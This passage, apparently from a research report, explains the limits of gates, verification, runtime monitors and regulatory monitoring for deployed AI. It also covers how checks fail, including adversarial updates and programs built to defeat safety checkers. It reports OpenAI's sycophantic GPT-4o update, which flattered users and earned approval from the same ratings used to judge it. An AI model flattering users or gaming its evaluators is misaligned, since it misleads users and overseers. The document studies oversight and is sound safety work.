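These theorems describe a different agent for each run length T, not one agent that runs forever. If T were infinite, the formula for q would give zero, and the agent would never ask a random question. A single agent's total added risk also can't shrink to zero as it runs, because later caution can't undo the risks it has already taken.

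A developer who wants a single endless run could keep q and ε fixed. The limit of Lεd/q would then hold forever, but the mentor would have to keep answering questions at a constant rate. The developer could instead use the doubling trick, which the 2025 paper mentions as a way to avoid fixing T in advance. The developer tunes the agent for a first period, then repeatedly restarts it with settings for a period twice as long as the last. If the situations stay within a bounded region, the share of steps with a question still falls to zero. The added risks of all the periods sum to a finite total, about nine times the limit for the first period with two features and 32 times with ten. To keep the total small, the developer would have to make the first period very long.

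An endless run also requires an extraordinarily reliable mentor. A doctor who makes one fatal mistake per million cases has no chance of an endless clean record. An agent that also had no chance would have zero regret, so the guarantee would be uninformative. The limit on added risk would still be informative if the run continued after a catastrophe. A 1% limit would mean that the agent causes, on average, at most 0.01 more catastrophes than the mentor would in the same situations.

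The 2025 paper also extends the method to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next. It measures how far an agent's rewards fall short of those the mentor would have received from the same starting point. Under some weaker standards, an agent only has to make the best of its current situation, so it could pass even if it had ruined everything on the first day. The paper proves that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero as T grows, though the total shortfall may still grow without limit.

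Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar case. The share of steps at which the agent asks for help also falls very slowly when there are many features. With ten features and constants of 1, the agent could ask at about 39% of the steps in a run of a billion.

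### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a guarantee for a single endless run, without needing the run's length in advance. The agent imitates a human demonstrator. It starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates each model's probability whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

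At each step the agent considers only its most probable models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. The rest of the time, it asks the demonstrator. If one model gives an action a 90% chance and another gives it 60%, the agent takes it 60% of the time. The more the models disagree, the more often the agent asks for help.

Let θ_t be the probability that the agent asks at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected value of

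θ_0³ + θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …

is finite over an endless run. The probability of asking must therefore fall towards zero, but the number of questions may still be infinite. If θ_t fell like 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite although the agent never stopped asking.

The true model always remains among the most probable models, which are the ones the agent considers, with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The value w is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true model, and α is a setting that determines how many models the agent considers. As long as the true model is among them, the agent is no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action.

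The paper's main safety result is that events very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the agent. Unlike the result on questions, it applies to a fixed number of steps and weakens as that number grows. The bound is also extremely loose. Suppose there are two possible actions, w is 1% and α is 0.01%. The bound then guarantees that the agent has at most a 1% chance of causing some disaster in a single step only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about one in 10^340,000.

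The agent did far better than this in a simulation. It imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three clients, each of whom would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The agent considered about half a million possible models. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, most of which had no client request. The agent asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

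The simulation met the theory's main assumption, that the true demonstrator is one of the agent's models. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They suggest that a close enough model might also keep disasters unlikely, but they have not proved it.

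## Can checking every output before release keep the total finite?

Checking every output before release can keep the total number of errors finite, but if the check can't always distinguish good outputs from bad ones, it has to become so strict that it also blocks nearly all the good ones. A proof that an output is correct avoids this trade-off, but few outputs come with one. No procedure can determine in advance, for every possible program, whether it will ever misbehave, but a monitor can stop each forbidden step just before it happens without that prediction.

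### Two demands on a gate

The monitors described so far raise an alarm after errors have reached users. A gate checks each item before it takes effect and either accepts or blocks it. The assistant's gate would check each of its million daily answers before anyone saw it.

Let δ_n now be the gate's false-acceptance rate at item n, the probability that it accepts the item if the item is bad. Let a_n be its true-acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts the item if the item is good. Scrivens demands both

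δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + … < ∞

and

a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … = ∞.

The condition on the δ_n keeps the expected number of accepted bad items finite. It also leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts a bad item, as long as no δ_n equals 1. The condition on the a_n rules out a gate that stays safe by withholding everything. This condition is weak, since a gate that accepted one good item in a thousand forever would meet it.

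Scrivens set these requirements for an AI system that keeps changing its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One bad change can corrupt everything such a system does afterwards, whereas a wrong answer from the assistant does not make the next answer worse. The mathematics still applies to outputs, because it depends only on how the gate's evidence differs between good and bad items.

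### Why a strict gate blocks good items

The gate sees some evidence x about each item, such as a score from another model. Let ℓ(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common x is among good items than among bad ones. One can then calculate the true-acceptance rate from the bad items alone, by averaging ℓ(x) over them and counting the blocked ones as zero:

a_n = E_bad[ℓ(x) × 1(gate accepts x)].

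Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, separates the two factors. For any number α above 1,

a_n ≤ (E_bad[ℓ(x)^α])^(1/α) × δ_n^(1 − 1/α).

The first factor depends on the evidence and not on the gate, so it is a constant C. With β = 1 − 1/α, which is below 1, the inequality becomes

a_n ≤ C δ_n^β.

Suppose the evidence is a normally distributed score, and good items score one standard deviation higher on average than bad ones. With α = 2, C is about 1.65 and β is one half. If a gate accepts one bad item in 10,000, the bound limits the share of good items it accepts to 1.65%. The best possible gate for this evidence accepts only 0.33%.

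Suppose the false-acceptance rate follows a power law, δ_n = 1/n^p with p above 1. The true-acceptance rate is then at most C/n^(pβ), and these bounds have a finite sum if pβ is above 1. A larger α brings β closer to 1, so some α makes pβ exceed 1, provided that C stays finite. Any gate on a power-law schedule therefore accepts only a finite expected number of good items. With δ_n = 1/n² and scores one standard deviation apart, the best gate would accept about five good items in an endless run, even if every item were good.

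### Eighty-seven good items in a million

Scrivens also calculates the most that a gate can accept in a run of fixed length. Suppose there are N items and the false-acceptance rates add up to a budget B. For normally distributed scores that are Δ standard deviations apart, the best gate accepts every item above a cut-off, and its true-acceptance rate is

a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Each further increase in δ buys a smaller increase in a, so the gate does best by spreading its budget evenly. If all N items are good, it accepts at most

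N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

of them on average.

With a million items, a budget of 1 and a separation of one standard deviation, the false-acceptance rate is one in a million. The cut-off is then 4.75 standard deviations above the average bad item and 3.75 above the average good one. Only about 87 of a million good items score that high. If the same budget had to cover a million times as many items, the gate would accept only about 800 of them.

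Better evidence makes a large difference:

| Separation in standard deviations | Good items accepted out of a million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 600,000 |

The budget is stricter than the assistant needs, because it treats every item as if it might be bad. If r_n is the assistant's error rate before the gate, the expected number of wrong answers that reach users is

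r_1δ_1 + r_2δ_2 + r_3δ_3 + ….

If 1% of a million daily answers are wrong, that is 10,000 wrong answers, and a gate that falsely accepts one in 10,000 of them would let through one a day on average. At a separation of one standard deviation, the gate would accept about 3,200 good answers a day, up from 87 but still only one in 300 of the good answers. If the assistant erred once in 10,000 answers, the gate could accept about 92,000 good answers a day with the same average of one wrong answer let through.

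Scrivens's theorem does not account for this benefit because it limits δ_n regardless of the share of bad items. If the r_n were summable, the gate could accept everything and the expected total of errors would still be finite. But if the assistant's error rate stays at 1%, the expected total is finite only if the δ_n are summable, so the theorem applies in full.

### When the theorem does not apply

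The theorem covers power-law schedules, but some summable schedules shrink more slowly, such as δ_n = 1/(n(ln n)²). For normally distributed scores, the best gate on this schedule keeps accepting good items indefinitely. As δ shrinks, the ratio of the gate's true-acceptance rate to δ grows faster than any power of ln(1/δ), which more than offsets the (ln n)² in the schedule. But if the mean scores of good and bad items are one standard deviation apart, the gate would accept only about 16 of the first million good items.

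Scrivens acknowledges this exception but claims in an appendix to the same paper that the impossibility holds for every summable schedule, even when the evidence changes over time. The appendix's argument gives a bound only for finite runs, and that bound grows with the length of the run, so the exception still holds.

The theorem also assumes that the gate's evidence never improves beyond some fixed quality. Suppose instead that the gate can examine each item k times, with independent errors each time. Averaging the results multiplies the separation by √k. The gate could then follow the 1/n² schedule and still accept half of all good items forever. It would need about 50 examinations per item at the end of the assistant's first day and about 73 after a year. This number grows only with the logarithm of n, like the number of votes in the system that solved the million-step puzzle. As with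 voting, the method would work less well if the examinations shared blind spots.

Finally, the theorem assumes that good and bad items overlap, so any evidence a good item produces could also come from a bad one. This is why the theorem does not contradict the finite mistake bounds for learning from corrections. In the example of ten drugs, the drug's name and the assistant's answer together determine whether the answer is right. A perfect gate therefore exists from the start, and the learner makes at most ten mistakes while finding it. Scrivens's theorem limits the best gate that any amount of learning could find for a given kind of evidence, so further corrections cannot help if the evidence does not distinguish good items from bad ones.

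### Classifiers against proofs

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested gates on small neural networks that control simulated robots. In the main experiment, a network with 240 parameters steered a robot around three obstacles, and the gate checked random changes to the network. About 19% of changes to a safe network left it safe.

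Eighteen classifier-based gates failed to meet the two demands. One that Scrivens trained in advance accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained during the run, blocked everything after step 42. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly kept accepting unsafe changes in the test.

These failures are weak evidence for the theorem, because most of the gates accepted a roughly constant share of unsafe changes, and any constant share above zero adds up to infinity. The more useful finding is that the gates had little evidence for telling safe changes from unsafe ones. In three standard robot simulations, the scores of safe and unsafe changes were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes can then accept only about 1.3% of safe ones.

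Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts a change only if there is a proof that it is safe. The gate starts from a network that keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle on a fixed list of routes. If changing the network's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d, then any change smaller than m/L keeps the path clear, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change. In the main experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the gate accepted changes smaller than about 0.0073. It accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the routes took 410 milliseconds.

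However, the proposed changes were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had classified. The proof-based gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of the original size. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the safety of tiny changes than about how the two gates perform on the same task.

The zero-error result also depends on L. In the main experiment, Scrivens estimated L by trying 300 changes and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5, which gives a safety margin but not a proof. For networks with 84 to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculated bounds on L analytically and describes the zero-error result as unconditional. With these bounds, the gate can accept only much smaller changes. For the largest network, the limit was 0.00003 with the analytical bound and 0.024 with the estimate. In every case, the proof covers only the listed routes.

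A single safe region limits how much a network can improve, so Scrivens repeatedly re-tested the improved network and drew a new region around it. These longer runs relied on estimated values of L. For a simulated arm that had to avoid obstacles, four of five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had six in 400 checks.

The largest experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current region and needed no new test. The other 42 led to re-tests with ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every re-test. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 re-tests and was unsafe at the end by this stricter standard. Even a correct value of L would therefore have guaranteed only that the model passed the chosen prompts.

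If a gate accepts a mathematical answer only when its proof passes a computer check, the gate's false-acceptance rate is zero, provided the checker works and the proof addresses the question asked. Such a gate can also keep accepting good answers forever. Most of the assistant's medical answers have no such proof. A gate could check a recommended dose against an approved table, but errors in the table, or in the diagnosis behind the recommendation, would still get through.

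### Why no procedure can settle every program's future

A proof about the whole system, made once before release, would remove the need to check each output. But no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden. The reason is the halting problem. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this result to AI agents. The argument has four steps:

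1. Suppose a checker could always determine, in finite time, whether an agent will ever take a forbidden action.
2. Take any program P, and build an agent that runs P internally and takes the forbidden action only if P stops.
3. This agent will take the forbidden action if P stops, and will never take it if P runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

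Nayebi forbids actions that violate corrigibility, which means remaining open to correction and shutdown. An attacker might turn a well-designed agent into an arbitrary program, which no general procedure could then certify.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless exactly if the conjecture is true. A test of every even number up to about two million found nothing wrong.

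The undecidability of the halting problem rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but a particular program can still be proved safe. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify the program in this example for all time, and a program that contains no instruction for opening the safe is even easier to certify.

Pérez-Acle adds that watching a program can prove that it breaks a safety rule, but never that it will always follow the rule. If a program forbidden to open the safe opens it, the violation is certain, but a program that has left the safe closed for a thousand steps may open it on the next. A requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer is even harder to check, because no finite record can prove either that a program meets it or that it doesn't.

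The same reasoning applies to promises about the assistant's errors. With a perfect judge, a 501st wrong answer would disprove the promise that it will make at most 500, but no record could confirm it. Observation can neither prove nor disprove a promise that the total will be finite, with no stated limit, because the errors could stop after any number, or resume after any error-free period and never stop.

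Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that any given reliable checker fails to certify. The program searches for the checker's certificate that the program is safe, and takes an unsafe action if it finds one. If the checker ever issued that certificate, the program would be unsafe and the checker would be wrong. A reliable checker therefore never issues it, so the program never takes the unsafe action and is safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

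Moser, Frolov and colleagues apply the same idea to gates for self-modification in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026). They imagine an update that runs a copy of the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Therefore, no automated gate that always reaches a verdict can both reject every bad update and accept every good one. Random decisions do not help if the gate must be right at least two thirds of the time on every update. Hiding the gate's code makes such an update harder to construct, but one still exists. A gate that accepts only updates with a proof of improvement rejects the bad ones, but it also rejects infinitely many good ones.

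*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) traces the problem to the tools an agent uses. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. If it can also run code and read the results, the combined system can perform any computation. In the paper's simplest example, an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program stops, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the harmless program will stop, no matter how well we understand the language model.

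Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make the argument about goals, using a system that changes its goal if a simulated program stops. They conclude that systems have to be checked while they run. That conclusion is too strong for a system simple enough to certify by proof in advance, but reasonable for one whose developers have no such proof.

Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each unit of work has at least a 95% chance of being correct, given that all earlier units were, a stretch of 13 units has at least an even chance of being correct throughout. Suppose a check after each stretch corrects a mistake 99% of the time. Over 100 units, the chance that any check fails to correct a mistake is then at most 3.8%. But each further stretch adds a risk of up to about 0.5%, so this bound approaches 100% as the run gets longer.

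### Limits on time and memory

A time limit makes certification possible in principle. A checker can find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can always be much faster than this. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction comes well before the time limit, the program has time to make it wrong.

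Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with up to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. A test of the first eight steps caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed 30% of those with 24. A test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program. But all seven checkers that did not use the full time limit were wrong every time on programs written to defeat them. Short tests may therefore work well for code that nobody designed to pass them, but they offer little protection against a system that has learned how they work.

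Limits on memory also help in theory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs long enough without outside input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state. If an inspector sees a state recur before any violation, they know that none will ever happen. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

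Franco and Gershenson prove that limiting an agent's context length, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools makes its safety decidable, if one can recognise a dangerous request. Removing any of the three limits makes it undecidable again. Even with all three, an inspector who can only observe the agent's choices may have to try every possible context, which means about ten billion trials for a context of ten digits. Reading the agent's code does not help in the worst case, because deciding whether the agent is safe is then PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution.

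Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps ahead is much easier and that a randomised test can do it efficiently. But if the agent's own choices are random, the test can miss very rare misbehaviour, as a random audit can.

Repeated certification over short periods can also miss a gradual decline. Moser and colleagues give an example with a benchmark that counts only tasks solved within a time limit. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from zero to five, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. A gate that perfectly measured the timed score would accept every update. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-testing the agent with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

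Engineers already use restricted designs that make certification practical. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in every transaction, so each one must end.

### Stopping a forbidden step

A monitor can stop a program just before it takes a forbidden step, without predicting whether it ever will. The computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed this method, called runtime enforcement, in 2000. The monitor examines each step before the program carries it out, and needs only the rule, the record so far and the next step. The Goldbach program could run under such a monitor without anyone knowing whether the conjecture is true, because the monitor would block the instruction to open the safe.

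Runtime enforcement works for rules that a program breaks at a definite step, such as "never delete a customer's records". It cannot enforce a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer, because an answer could always still come at a later step.

A monitor can even enforce a limit on total errors by counting them, provided the service is allowed to end. Suppose a perfect judge labels every answer as soon as the assistant gives it, and the monitor shuts the assistant down after the 500th error. The assistant will then make at most 500 errors, however it changes. But with an error rate of 1%, it would probably be shut down after little more than an hour.

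Runtime enforcement works only if the monitor can detect the forbidden step. This is easy for an attempted payment above a fixed limit but not for a wrong diagnosis. A monitor that has to identify a wrong diagnosis from imperfect evidence is again a gate with a false-acceptance rate above zero.

Recognising dangerous code is also difficult, because infinitely many programs can do the same thing. Franco and Gershenson prove that no automatic guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking harmless programs. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes a code interpreter, since the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data. Blocking the harmful effect, for example by controlling access to the customer records, is often easier than judging all the code that might try to delete them.

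Stopping must also be safe. An assistant that withholds an answer usually causes only inconvenience, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable. A monitor can't prevent a car crash by blocking only the last step before the collision, because the car can't stop instantly. It must keep the car out of any state from which braking would come too late. Identifying those states requires a model of how the car moves, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

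## What do monitoring programmes and rules promise in practice?

Monitoring programmes and rules mostly promise that someone will collect data, investigate problems and keep records. They rarely promise that errors will stay below a stated number. The EU's monitoring rule for high-risk AI sets no such number, and experts consulted by the US government said that the field lacks agreed ways to measure one. A company's evaluations can run as planned while its users receive worse answers.

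### What US experts found missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects experts' complaints for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It draws on three workshops held in spring 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers.

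They divide monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it follows the law, and what its large-scale effects are. Only the first comes close to measuring an error rate. Their definition of monitoring includes any type of measurement and doesn't require it to be continuous, so a company that surveyed its users once a year could say it monitors its system.

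Workshop participants said that there were no standards to compare a monitoring programme against, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do when a monitor found something odd. Different uses of AI also need different measures, which makes common tools hard to build. One participant said that recording the uncertainty in monitoring results was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". If a judge finds eight errors in 1,000 of the assistant's answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.6%, so the sample can't show whether the assistant meets a 1% limit.

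Nobody sees the whole system. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and the customers cannot see inside the model. Employees may use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer doesn't know about. A random audit gives a bound only for outputs the auditor could have selected, so the bound does not cover outputs from these hidden uses. In 2026 an outside review found that one AI laboratory's monitoring did not cover some of its internal activity.

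Incident reports fill few of these gaps. Rao and colleagues found that incident databases use different criteria, and participants said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Calculating an error rate from a count of reported incidents also requires knowing how many outputs the system produced and what share of its errors people reported.

The NIST report documents these problems and sets no requirements, so it does not ask anyone for a numerical error bound.

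### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to monitor them after release. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation.

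Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. It does not set an error limit, a confidence level, a share of outputs to check or a maximum delay in detecting a failure. A provider could use a random audit or a betting monitor to comply, but the article does not require either.

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) does not postpone it by name. But the amendment does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, and until those apply, providers have few requirements to check their systems against. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and law enforcement,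 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not include high-risk systems among the areas where enforcement began in August 2026.

Many older systems may never come under the duty. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act will generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Yet a system's error rate can rise without any design change if its users or the correct answers change.

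The false-alarm bound for a betting monitor holds only while someone keeps supplying correct labels, and the bound doesn't oblige anyone to do so. The law, by contrast, names a responsible company, and the EU's AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking the AI Act. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could have fields for each provider's error limit, sampling method and expected detection delay, but providers won't have to use it.

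### Monitoring in medicine

In 2025, some researchers in clinical AI proposed building statistical guarantees into monitoring. They argued that hospitals and manufacturers should treat monitoring as two separate hypothesis tests, one for a change in the data and one for a fall in the system's performance. Each test would come with stated rates of false alarms and missed failures, which would hold under assumptions written down in advance. The researchers described current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. A review had found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

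An alarm from the first test alone would give doctors no reason to stop using a system, because the data can change without making the system less accurate. An alarm from the second test could give them a reason, but that test needs correct diagnoses, which may arrive months later.

The FDA mainly reviews manufacturers' plans. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA described what manufacturers could submit about monitoring a device's performance in use. It did not set a single error limit for all AI devices, which would make little sense for products as different as a sleep tracker and a cancer test.

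### When the audited model changes

Evidence about a model can become outdated when its provider changes the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly this happens to fairness audits. New York City, for example, requires employers to have AI hiring tools independently audited for bias, and employers can rely on each audit for up to a year.

Facchini asked language models to decide from a pitch whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins, and three of the six universities were elite. Facchini gave each model all 216 combinations 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

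Of the four models in the first audit, only one was still available in the same way a year later.

| Model audited in September 2025 | Notice period in the provider's or host's policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 6 months | Still available in September 2026; OpenAI later gave 3 months' notice of its shutdown |
| Mistral Large | 6 months | Retired in May 2026 after 3 months' notice |
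| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | None stated | Shut down in June 2026 after 3.5 months' notice |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the service used for the audit |

GPT-4.1 received the same prompts under the same model name in 2025 and 2026, but its pattern of bias changed. It gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. Its preference for French over white American names disappeared. A joint test of nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 tries.

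This is good evidence that something changed, but weak evidence about what. None of the nine effects changed significantly on its own under Facchini's strictest test, which treats the names as a sample and corrects for making nine comparisons. The 2025 responses were also saved without the name of the model that produced them, so Facchini had to rely on the saved code to identify it. The change in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was clearer. Its preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in only five weeks, and this increase was significant under the same test. However, each of these audits was run only once per date, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

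The general bias lasted longer than the individual results. All 16 runs on the main pitch favoured elite founders, but the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. The bias could also change form in a new model. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

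Facchini proposes auditing whole classes of models, recording the model version in every response, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. Auditing a class could show that a bias is common, but a numerical bound also requires measuring the size of the effect in the current model. Recording the version would reveal a replacement, such as Google's redirection of requests from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 in October 2026, but might not reveal a change to the servers or safety filters around an unchanged model. Repeating the audit works only if the customer learns of the change, and Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. A monitor that samples current outputs can detect a change without notice, but doing so takes time.

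### Two declines that evaluations missed

The first decline came from faults in the servers that ran Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that made the models' answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic was running benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and tried each change on a small group before wider release.

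On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the problem worse, and the error affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

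Users noticed the decline first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic initially could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The company says that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic began deploying fixes in early September and promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

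Continuous evaluation might not have caught the first bug quickly. Suppose the assistant's error rate is at its 1% limit and a similar bug raises the rate by ten percentage points on 0.8% of requests. The overall rate rises to only 1.08%. A betting monitor with the best stake would need about 95,000 labels to detect this increase, which would take three months at a thousand labels a day. If the bug affected 16% of requests, it would need only about 330 labels.

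Averages also hid how many people the bug affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during this period. Some had many messages misrouted, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server. An evaluation that tracked individual users could have identified those affected sooner than one that pooled all requests.

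The second decline came from a model update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities, behaviour and safety, and let a small number of users try it. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model.

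None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of good advice. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because user results were positive. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the earlier version.

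The checks before release missed the problem, and monitoring after release took about two days to find it. A larger trial might not have helped, because it would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also used such ratings to judge it, so a model that had learned to earn approval by flattery could score well.

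### Questioning a guarantee

Suppose the assistant's developer advertises that "continuous monitoring guarantees with 95% confidence that errors stay below 1%". Customers could reasonably understand this precise-sounding claim in very different ways.

Anyone relying on a 1% error limit would first need to know what counts as an error and who decides. If the standard covers wrong drug doses but not flattery, an assistant could become as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update without exceeding the limit. If another model supplies the labels, the 1% applies to what that model labels as errors.

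Saying that errors will "stay" within a bound suggests a promise about the future. A random audit can bound the errors in answers the system has already given, but bounding the errors in future answers requires an assumption about how fast the error rate can change.

The 1% limit could apply to each day or to the average since launch. That average could stay within 1% even if a large share of one day's answers were wrong.

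The term "continuous monitoring" doesn't specify how many answers anyone checks. A programme might measure the assistant's response time every second while doctors read one answer in a thousand, or none.

The 95% is just as unclear. It could mean that a bound has a 5% chance of ever being wrong, or that each day's bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case about 18 daily bounds a year could be wrong. It could also mean a 5% limit on false alarms, which would not limit the chance of missing a real failure.

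Finally, the claim omits how long a failure could last before an alarm and what the developer would do next, even though an alarm protects people only if someone reads it and acts on it.

The developer could instead publish a longer claim that might be true:

> Each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being checked, decided by a lottery that the assistant cannot predict. Doctors label the selected answers by our published standard. In the first 100 days they found 900 errors. We are 95% confident that they would have found fewer than 980,000 errors if they had checked all 100 million answers. That limit is an average error rate of 0.98% since launch and does not cover future answers. If the error rate rises to a steady 5%, we expect an alarm within about 31 hours on average, including one day for labelling. The assistant would give about 65,000 wrong answers in that time. While the error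 rate is at most 1%, the average wait for a false alarm is at least a year. After an alarm, we restore the previous version and investigate.

The first paragraph uses the audit bound from earlier, with its settings chosen before launch. The second uses a monitor that restarts its bets at every label. Both paragraphs still hold if the assistant changes, as long as the labels are correct. The 31 hours apply only to a failure of the stated size, and a rise to 1.1% could go unnoticed for months. The claim also depends on the previous version being better, which the developer would have to check after restoring it.

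### Discipline or false comfort?

Some writers on safety value modest guarantees because they force developers to make decisions early. Developers must define an error, choose a limit and pay for labels before they can calculate a bound. A bound can also support a larger argument. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a limit on the error rate is useful because a separate argument explains why errors at that rate would be harmless.

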